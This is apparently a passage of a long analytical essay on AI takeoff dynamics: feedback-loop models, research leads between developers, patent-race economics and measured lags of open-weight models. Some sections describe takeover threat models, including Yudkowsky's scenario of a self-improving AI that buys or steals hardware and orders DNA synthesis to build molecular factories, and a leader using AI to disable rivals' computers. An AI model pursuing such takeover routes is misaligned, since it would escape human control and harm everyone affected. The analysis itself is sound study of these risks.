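Growth sustains itself once 7.5f exceeds 1, or when f is above about 13%. This matches the published threshold, although the full model is more detailed.

Chip research supplies two thirds of the total. If people still did all the chip research, the threshold would rise to 40%. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. The result therefore depends heavily on the high historical returns to chip research, which may not last.

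The 13% figure also depends on σ being 1, which means that tasks only humans can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in reality. With them, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough, as in Tadepalli's second condition.

If the feedback only just crosses the threshold, output may take many decades to reach infinity in the equations. In one rough calculation that ignores bottlenecks, output reaches infinity within six years if software research is fully automated and there is a little automation elsewhere. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate without making growth explosive.

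For an individual AI company, the loop works through revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading developer's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If a company always spent the same share of its revenue on chips, a tenfold rise in revenue would buy ten times the training compute, which would add another 15 points and lead to the next tenfold rise in revenue. On these figures, revenue alone gives the loop a strength of about 1.

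The true strength is probably well below 1. Revenue grew partly because more customers discovered AI, and it also depends on how many chips companies use to serve them. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's revenue growth, which has been tenfold a year for several years, to slow soon.

### Research taste and experiments

The model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, covers the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence and treats exploration costs in more detail than the other models. In this model, research effort is the rate at which a laboratory runs experiments multiplied by its research taste, which determines how much it gains from each experiment.

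In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, which lets researchers run experiments faster. Further improvements in coding then help less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help.

The fastest takeoffs usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capabilities faster than the last. Suppose the rate of experiments is fixed and taste grows in proportion to A^τ. Ignoring duplicated work, the research equation becomes:

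dA/dt = constant × A^τ × A^(1−β)

Percentage growth speeds up if τ is greater than β. At β = 0.5, this requires each doubling of efficiency to make the average experiment more than 1.4 times as valuable.

Skipping bad ideas could supply only part of that gain. In the earlier example, perfect judgement gave a 50-fold improvement, which the laboratory would use up after about 11 doublings.

Simulations of the model range from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until developers get more chips. In December 2025, with forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

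METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the complexity of the AI Futures Model. It counts 33 parameters in that model and uses 8 instead. One of the 33 determines whether successive doublings of METR's time horizon get easier. Changing it could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which seems too large a shift for such a poorly understood input.

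The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update brought their forecasts slightly closer and made them less dependent on time horizons by adding two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding.

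The coding method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the extra work engineers get done because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was twofold, that the extra work doubled every five months, and that uplift would be twentyfold once AI could do all the coding. The extra work must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.2-fold, this growth would take almost a year longer. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them twelve times as productive, and this applied to coding, it would take four months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on present uplift, which is among the hardest quantities in this field to measure.

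All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people guessed the inputs to each method, though they say they tried to do so before looking at the results. In the latest update, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

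The forecasters also changed how they model takeoff. Earlier versions let software improvements take effect without a new training run. The latest version simulates the training of the leading AI model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. After seeing the research, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves, which makes very fast takeoffs more likely.

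### The results side by side

| Model | Returns to research | Experiments | Hardware growth | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Research equation for software and hardware | Experimental compute is an input | Included | AGI in 2040, or about a decade earlier with newer data |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | w × r of 0.4 to 3.6, falling to zero at a ceiling | Fixed compute, σ = 1 | None | About 60% chance of over three years of progress in one year, 20% for over ten |
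| Tadepalli | r of 0.45 to 2.52, plus a condition on new tasks | Left out | None | Self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of draws |
| Davidson and colleagues | Different in each sector, highest for chips | No bottleneck, σ = 1 | Paid for out of output | Explosive growth once AI does 13% of tasks in every sector |
| AI Futures Project | Better taste against harder ideas | Compute limits the rate of experiments | Included | 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding (Lifland) |

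These results can't be averaged because they are estimates of different things. The two models with fixed chips both give acceleration close to even odds because their central estimates of the returns, 1.2 and 1.07, are just above the threshold. Both estimates draw on much of the same research, so they aren't independent evidence that the true value is near 1. Letting hardware grow makes acceleration more likely but adds a slower process, so takeoff may not be faster.

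### What forecasters expected in 2025

Forecasters can also judge the chance of acceleration directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports an August 2025 survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

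Both groups also considered a future in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The medians could easily have been different, because there were so few participants and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

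AI progress has sped up since the survey. METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and it considered a threefold rise plausible. Most of the public measures that Epoch AI tested also sped up; the exception was an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. METR reports that survey participants thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply and expected improvements made after pre-training to speed up most. This fits METR's later view that training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration.

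A doubling at one company doesn't meet the survey's threshold. The two-year period must begin by the start of 2027 to finish before 2029. If effective compute grew at twice the 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, it would have to grow at four times that pace in 2028 to meet the threshold. But METR measured Anthropic's doubling against a baseline that starts in 2024, when progress may already have been faster than in the survey's baseline. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be more than twofold by the survey's standard, and the superforecasters' 8% estimate now looks too low.

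## When a research lead grows and when it shrinks

Forecasts of takeoff usually follow the leading developer or the whole field, which leaves open whether one developer would pull far ahead of the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes why some people expect a single winner. They argue that once AI systems do most or all AI research, progress depends only on how good the best available systems are at it, so whoever automates research first, even by a small margin, can build a lead that nobody can overcome. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the weaker claim that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

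The research equation supports the weaker claim when returns are high enough, but it doesn't support the stronger one, because a capability gap can become enormous while the follower stays the same number of months behind.

### Two developers on the same curve

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and have both fully automated their research, and neither can see the other's work. If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, each developer follows the same equation:

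dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

The right side depends on A but not on the date, so a developer at a given level of efficiency improves at the same speed whenever it gets there. A follower that is four months behind therefore reaches each later level four months after the leader did, and the time lag stays constant whatever the values of λ and β.

The ratio of their efficiencies can still change. Write A_L for the leader's efficiency and A_F for the follower's. Subtracting the follower's percentage growth from the leader's gives the growth rate of the ratio:

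growth rate of A_L/A_F = constant × (A_L^(λ−β) − A_F^(λ−β))

Since A_L is larger than A_F, the ratio grows if λ exceeds β, shrinks if λ is smaller, and stays the same if the two are equal. The table applies this to the four cases used earlier, with a lag of four months. In each case, the follower starts with an efficiency of 1 and takes six months to double it.

| λ | β | r | Leader's advantage at the start | Leader's advantage when its efficiency reaches 1,024 |
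|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Research progress can accelerate on its own without giving the leader an overwhelming advantage. At r = 1.2, for example, the leader is only 2.4 times ahead after a thousandfold improvement.

The size of the gap depends on how many doublings fit into the lag. With steady growth, the leader's advantage is 2^(lag / doubling time). If efficiency doubles every six months, a four-month lag makes the leader 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as efficient. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lag contains 8.7 doublings and makes the leader about 400 times as efficient. A gap that large could occur even with r below 1 if automation made research fast enough at the start, but it would then narrow as progress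 slowed.

In both cases the follower will reach the leader's current efficiency in four months. If efficiency has a ceiling that both developers can reach, the follower catches up four months after the leader reaches it.

### What changes the lag

The lag changes if the follower covers the same ground faster or slower than the leader did. If it moves at v times the leader's speed at the same level of efficiency, then:

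change in the lag per month = 1 − v

At v = 1.25, the follower gains a quarter of a month every month and closes a four-month lag in 16 months.

Unequal computing power is the simplest reason for v to differ from 1. If chips supply both the AI researchers and the experiments, a developer with twice as many chips has twice the research effort at the same efficiency. At λ = 0.6, it makes discoveries 1.5 times as fast. A follower that starts four months behind would be about eight months behind after a year if it had half the leader's chips, but would catch up in just under eight months if it had twice as many.

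A richer follower may not have that long. At r = 2, with a first doubling of two weeks, the leader's efficiency grows a thousandfold in about nine weeks. In that time, a follower with twice the chips gains only about a month.

The lag also stays constant only if neither developer gets new chips. If both double their stock every year, a follower four months behind reaches each level with 1.26 times the chips the leader had at that level. At λ = 0.6, this makes v about 1.15, and the lag halves in 19 months. Equal growth in both developers' inputs therefore helps the follower, so a field that advances mainly through rising budgets should be less prone to runaway leads than one that advances through software feedback alone.

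A leader can spend its revenue on chips to build better models, which bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already benefit from this loop. But reinvestment doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. If a company's revenue depends only on how good its own models are, the follower earns four months later what the leader earns now, and can buy the same chips. The lag grows if revenue also depends on being ahead of competitors. For example, if the leader takes 60% of a fixed market and the follower 40%, and both spend the same share of revenue on chips, the leader gets 1.5 times as many. At λ = 0.6, the follower then falls about 2.6 months further behind each year. Investors who prefer to fund the leader can have the same effect.

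Spillovers between developers make a research lead harder to keep. Burtsev extends his ratio of feedback to research difficulty to cover several developers, each of which benefits from its own progress and from that of the others. We can apply his equations to two identical laboratories, each with a ratio of 0.7 from its own feedback and another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The ratio for the two together is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so improvements that both make are self-amplifying, although they would not be for either laboratory alone. The ratio for the gap between them is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so a small lead fades. The gap grows only if the ratio from a laboratory's own feedback exceeds the spillover by more than 1.

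Burtsev also simulates larger networks. When three closed laboratories exchange little, their capabilities gradually diverge, and the first of them takes 6.1 years to get from AGI to a much higher level he calls superintelligence. In an open network with strong exchange, that transition takes 2.8 years, even though the developers put in 20% less effort. Openness can therefore both speed up takeoff and make a single winner less likely. But Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, and the two networks also differ in the strength of each laboratory's own feedback and the length of the development cycle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

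### Who gains from high exploration costs

Experiments use most of the research computing power at the developers whose figures are public, and this can help either the richer developer or the follower.

Suppose a realistic test of a new training method costs $100 million and one idea in 50 works. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on tests can expect one success a year, while a developer that spends $500 million can expect one a decade. But success is partly luck, so the smaller developer still has about a 10% chance of finding an idea that works in any given year, compared with 64% for the larger one.

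A follower that learns which of the 50 ideas worked can skip the other 49, so it spends $100 million where the leader spent $5 billion. Copying rarely saves that much, because the follower still has to make the idea work in a different system. METR estimated that copying cut the effort eightfold for the NanoGPT speedrun. If the same were true of everything the leader had already done, then at λ = 0.6 the follower would move 3.5 times as fast as the leader had and would close a four-month lag in about seven weeks.

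A follower can only copy results that have leaked. If results take three months to reach rivals, copying can reduce the lag to three months but no further. If efficiency doubles every six months, a follower three months behind has about 70% of the leader's efficiency. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 90 times as efficient as the follower. A leak delay that keeps rivals close today could therefore leave them far behind in a fast takeoff.

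If AI made exploration much cheaper, spending more would give a lab less of a lead, and rivals would save less by copying it. The leader might instead gain from better research taste, because rivals could copy the experiments it had chosen but not its ability to choose the next ones.

### When a rival gives up

These calculations assume that both developers keep working no matter how large the gap becomes. But a follower might stop spending if it decides it can't win. Economists have studied this decision in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets most of the reward.

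Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny lead can end a race. In their first model, each firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and the patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two. A firm that starts a day late has almost the same chance of winning as its rival, yet it drops out immediately. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in was worthwhile even against a rival. The follower would then have to quit, and because it can foresee this, it quits now.

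This result depends on two assumptions. The race must be unprofitable for two firms, or the follower would stay in. The follower must also be unable to overtake the leader in accumulated research. Fudenberg et al. relax the second assumption in two ways.

If a model divides research into stages, a follower might complete the first stage by luck while the leader is still working on it. That possibility may keep the follower in the race, depending on the costs and the chances of success. If the follower does get ahead, the former leader may quit instead.

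The other is to have firms learn about each other's progress with a delay. Suppose a firm can take one research step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and sees its rival's choice only after making its own. A follower two or more steps behind gives up. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader will take only one.

For example, suppose the patent is worth 20, taking one step costs 1 and taking two at once costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 70% of the time and one step otherwise. The follower gives up 80% of the time and takes two steps the other 20%. It ties with the leader in the 6% of races where it takes two steps and the leader takes one. A coin toss decides ties, so the follower wins 3% of races. As the delay in information shrinks to zero, so does the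 follower's chance of winning, and any lead ends the race.

AI laboratories resemble the firms in this last model because they can see rivals' released products but not their latest internal systems. The assumption that two firms can't both profit fits less well, since a company in second place can still sell a useful AI system.

In other models, the follower stays in the race but tries less hard. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added uncertainty about technology and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. Uncertainty gives the follower a reason to continue, but a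 unit of effort is usually worth more to the firm closer to the prize. Leads therefore tend to grow, because the leader does more research.

Some experimental evidence supports this pattern. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired volunteers in simulated patent races and found that average effort was highest when the players were tied.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models a race with no finish line. Two firms keep innovating and earn profits as they go, and a firm that has fallen behind must draw level before it can take the lead. Under the fiercest price competition, tied firms earn nothing. If each innovation cuts costs by 20%, a firm earns 20% of the industry's revenue as profit when it is one step ahead, 36% when it is two steps ahead and 49% when it is three steps ahead.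 A leader therefore gains less from each further step, with the first adding 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 13.

Tied firms have the strongest motive to innovate, because innovating lets them escape competition. A little imitation usually speeds up growth by creating more ties, but a lot of it slows growth toward zero, because a firm whose lead vanishes at once has no reason to pay for research.

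In these models, whether rivalry produces one winner depends largely on which levels of AI earn a reward. If the first developer to reach some level gets nearly everything, AI development is like a patent race, and followers may give up or fall further behind. If developers earn money at every level, AI development is more like the industry in Aghion's model, where leaders have less reason to hurry. None of these models includes AI that speeds up its own research, which would make an extra step worth more to a leader than the immediate profit from it.

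### Closeness, secrecy and risk

Rivalry can also change how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

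Teams also differ from a single careful developer in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leading team chooses:

safety = lead / enmity

Safety can't exceed 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40%. The leader can be this safe because the second team would rather lose than take the extra risk it would need to win.

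The effect of information is less obvious. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| What teams know | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

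Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is close to a rival has less reason to take extreme risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so disaster is likely only if every team is weak. When teams know every team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Close races are more common with more competitors, so the 42% in the first column rises to 67% with five teams instead of two.

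In this model a larger lead is safer, so spillovers that prevent a single winner could also make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology might also reduce enmity, which would make a disaster less likely. Their model leaves out much that could matter. Teams choose only once, they can't learn from small accidents, and each unit of safety reduces their competitiveness by the same amount.

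In the two-developer calculation, a developer four months ahead can stop for up to four months to test its systems before an equal rival catches up, whether efficiency doubles every six months or every two weeks. But in a faster takeoff, the testing done in those four months has to cover a much larger jump in capability.

### One project or a whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether one project could overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world couldn't keep up. Hanson expected many developers to contribute small improvements that spread.

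In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described how the first system with sustainable returns might get far ahead of others. In his scenario, the system rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to far more hardware, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster computers.

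Bostrom, who made the case for a single winner in *Superintelligence*, put more weight on timing. He argued that the first project will probably finish before a second one begins if a takeoff lasts days or weeks, but that several projects will probably be under way at once if it lasts decades. This fits the two-developer calculation, in which the gap becomes extreme when the takeoff is short compared with the lag.

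In the opposing view, which Yudkowsky called combustion and roughly attributed to Hanson, each AI contributes only a small share of progress, so it would gain much more from everyone else's discoveries than from improving itself. Hanson still expects fast growth, and has predicted that the world economy could double every month to every year, but the growth is spread across many participants.

Burtsev's equations can express this disagreement. Suppose ten developers each have a ratio of 0.3 from their own feedback and gain 0.1 from each of the other nine. The field as a whole has a ratio of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so it accelerates, but the ratio for a gap between any two developers is only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This is roughly Hanson's view. In Yudkowsky's view, one system's own feedback is far above 1 and spillovers are too slow to matter. They could therefore agree that AI progress will accelerate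 and still disagree about how much of each improvement spreads to other developers, and how quickly.

They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. If it comes mainly from a few general methods, a developer that finds one could improve at everything at once. If it consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, no single discovery gives a large lead, and a developer has to get most of them from others.

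Hanson still held the second view in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. He doubted that the measured gains showed a lasting acceleration. Even if AI did take off in mathematics and coding, he expected it to take decades to transform the rest of the economy, because those skills wouldn't help it learn most other jobs much faster. This is a reason to doubt that one company could soon dominate the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could dominate AI research, where coding and mathematics are a large part of the work.

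Experience since 2008 partly supports each side. AI models learned a wide range of skills from a few general training methods, which looks more like Yudkowsky's view. But they needed vast amounts of human writing and the work of thousands of researchers, and several companies used similar methods at about the same time, as Hanson would expect. Developers have also built AI that predicts protein structures well, a step in Yudkowsky's story that turned out not to require a runaway system. None of this is decisive, because both men were mainly describing what would happen once AI did the research itself.

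### From a research lead to power over others

In the extreme case, a lead becomes what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence would have such an advantage. That belief is about military and economic power, and a lead in algorithmic efficiency doesn't show that it is true.

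A developer with 400 times its rival's efficiency could run about 400 times as many AI workers on the same chips. How much more it could produce depends on what else the work requires. If labour and physical inputs such as factories, materials and laboratories have equal weights, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, 400 times the labour only doubles output. At σ = 1, it raises output 20-fold. A large lead could therefore be worth much less in manufacturing or military logistics than in software.

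Chips may also limit what the leader can deploy. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times the computing capacity that AGI does, and a developer has twice what it needs for AGI, so it has to expand its capacity 50-fold. This takes almost 16 years at the 28% annual growth he assumes. It takes a little over three years if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a recent estimate for the world's stock of AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More efficient software could shorten the wait, but if the leader depended on new chips, its rivals would have far longer than four months to catch up.

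Some uses of a lead need few physical inputs. An AI far better than its rivals at finding and exploiting software weaknesses could steal research, disable competitors' computers or disrupt an army's communications. Hanson accepts that a single AI with such an advantage could upset the balance of power. He worries less if many companies have similar systems, since their customers could use them for defence.

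With equal inputs and no interference, a follower four months behind will have the leader's current capabilities in four months. A 400-fold gap therefore gives the leader lasting power only if it uses that time to stop its rival from advancing. It might take over the rival's computers, buy most of the available chips or persuade a government to shut the rival down. A government could also use the same four months to take control of the leader.

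## How long AI leads have lasted, and what could change that

Leads in AI capabilities have so far become shorter. If one developer were pulling away from the others, its models should stay at the top of the rankings for longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the top position changed hands 17 times between then and mid-2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

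These figures exaggerate how often one company overtook another, because they count models rather than companies. For example, GPT-5 Pro scored half a point more than GPT-5 in October 2025, but both are OpenAI models. Many of the differences are also smaller than the measurement error. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score had an uncertainty range more than 10 points wide.

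Which model leads can also depend on the subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 still led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Epoch AI calculates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's overall lead equaled about seven weeks of progress.

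However, the lead has moved among a small group of companies. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023. Each company's lead can be brief while the group stays ahead of everyone else.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the best record of how long followers take to catch up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months, or six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

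The best open model was 8 points behind on an average day. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, so the six-month figure may be more realistic. Epoch AI had earlier found that the lag averaged three months and about 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025.

Both estimates probably make the gap look too small. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Epoch AI also can't score models that have too few public results, so it misses the strongest models that closed developers keep to themselves.

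In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind the best closed models in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a longer lag on longer tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

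AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But an AI that does research on its own will also need to complete long projects, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant to takeoff.

AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that followers were catching up. Newer results don't clearly continue that trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In October, its *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills.

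| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Open and closed models on short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models in simulated network attacks, July 2026 | 7 months |
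| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on a cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The rows overlap a lot, since the strongest recent open models have mostly been Chinese. They all show how long ago leaders first reached the level followers have now, which doesn't tell us how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

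The same lag also means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Models without step-by-step reasoning improve by 6 ECI points a year, so a four-month lag equals 2 points, compared with almost 5 if the rate is 14 points a year.

### How followers catch up

A follower can learn a lot from a rival's product as well as from published research, because the product shows that an approach works and is worth the cost of copying. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024 and released the full version of o1 in December. By the end of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open model, R1, that rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Other developers could then download and study R1.

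Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge from their old company, including which experiments failed. It's hard to measure how much this matters. According to a list quoted by thezvi, the data METR saw at Anthropic included records attributing progress to particular staff members. If a few people account for much of a company's progress, a rival could gain a lot by hiring one of them. But a new employee's knowledge of the old company's work soon goes out of date.

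Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. This transfers only what appears in the outputs outsiders can get, so it could leave followers with uneven skills. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible if the leading models refuse most requests to attack computers, because a follower would then have few examples to learn from.

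Finally, matching a capability level that has already been reached gets cheaper for everyone. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. A company therefore can't charge a high price for the same capability for long, which gives it a strong reason to keep improving its models.

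### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

Catch-up efficiency measures how quickly the computing power needed to train a model to an already known level falls. The estimates given earlier range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold. The true rate matters a lot to a follower with fewer chips. Suppose a leader has just reached a new level, and a follower has a tenth of the training compute the leader used. The table shows how long the follower would take to reach the same level if it benefited from all the efficiency gains.

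| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time to catch up with the same compute | Time if the follower's compute grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

If both developers' compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the follower had to make every discovery itself, it would stay about 18 months behind, the time its compute would take to grow tenfold. Measured lags are much shorter, which suggests that followers get a lot of their efficiency from other developers' work.

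Some real followers plausibly have about a tenth of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released two weeks earlier, took 4.8 × 10^24, about a fourteenth as many. But Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and a developer's total computing power can differ a lot from what it uses for one model.

The same data show why estimates of catch-up efficiency vary so much. DeepSeek V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the computing power, which implies a 15-fold improvement a year. Kimi K2.5 slightly beat xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months later with about 1/86 of the computing power, which implies an improvement of more than 3,000-fold a year. Efficiency surely didn't improve that quickly. The estimate of Grok 4's computing power is speculative, and xAI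 may have used far more than the model's score required. Comparing two developers this way also measures differences in their skill or spending, not just progress over time.

Catching up through distillation also takes less compute than making the same progress from scratch, because the follower's training compute doesn't include what the leader used on the original model. A high catch-up rate therefore doesn't show that a leader could improve its own efficiency just as fast.

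### Models that rivals never see

A developer could make imitation harder by using its best models only for its own research. Rivals couldn't train on those models' outputs, and public rankings wouldn't include the models.

METR found several unreleased models at Anthropic, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022, so keeping models internal isn't new. Anthropic might need time to test some of these models before selling them. Other companies presumably have internal models too, so any lead Anthropic has over them depends on how much better its own are.

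Suppose a leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. A follower that is four months behind the released models is then seven months behind the internal ones. If the leader improves by 14 ECI points a year, the true gap is about 8 points instead of 5. If the leader's pace doubled, a seven-month gap would be about 16 points.

The same model can also be more useful inside the company that made it. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do. That is a loose guess, but a company with large data centres can clearly run far more copies for its own research than most customers could afford.

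A company that withholds a model loses sales, and at the recent pace a rival may release something better within a few months. A profit-seeking developer would withhold a model for long only if it expected to gain more from using the model for research than from selling it. That could become common as AI gets better at research.

Anthropic also keeps its methods secret. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's report by arguing that helping others go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. His argument implies that rivals could copy at least some of what Anthropic is doing. If the speed-up came only from having more chips, a description of its causes would help them little.

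Secrecy also can't guarantee a lead, because other laboratories may find the same methods on their own. By September 2026, Anthropic's progress had been unusually fast for almost a year, yet OpenAI had the top ECI score. Whatever was speeding up Anthropic's research hadn't given it a clear lead among released models, although Anthropic may have had better unreleased ones.

### Computing power is harder to copy

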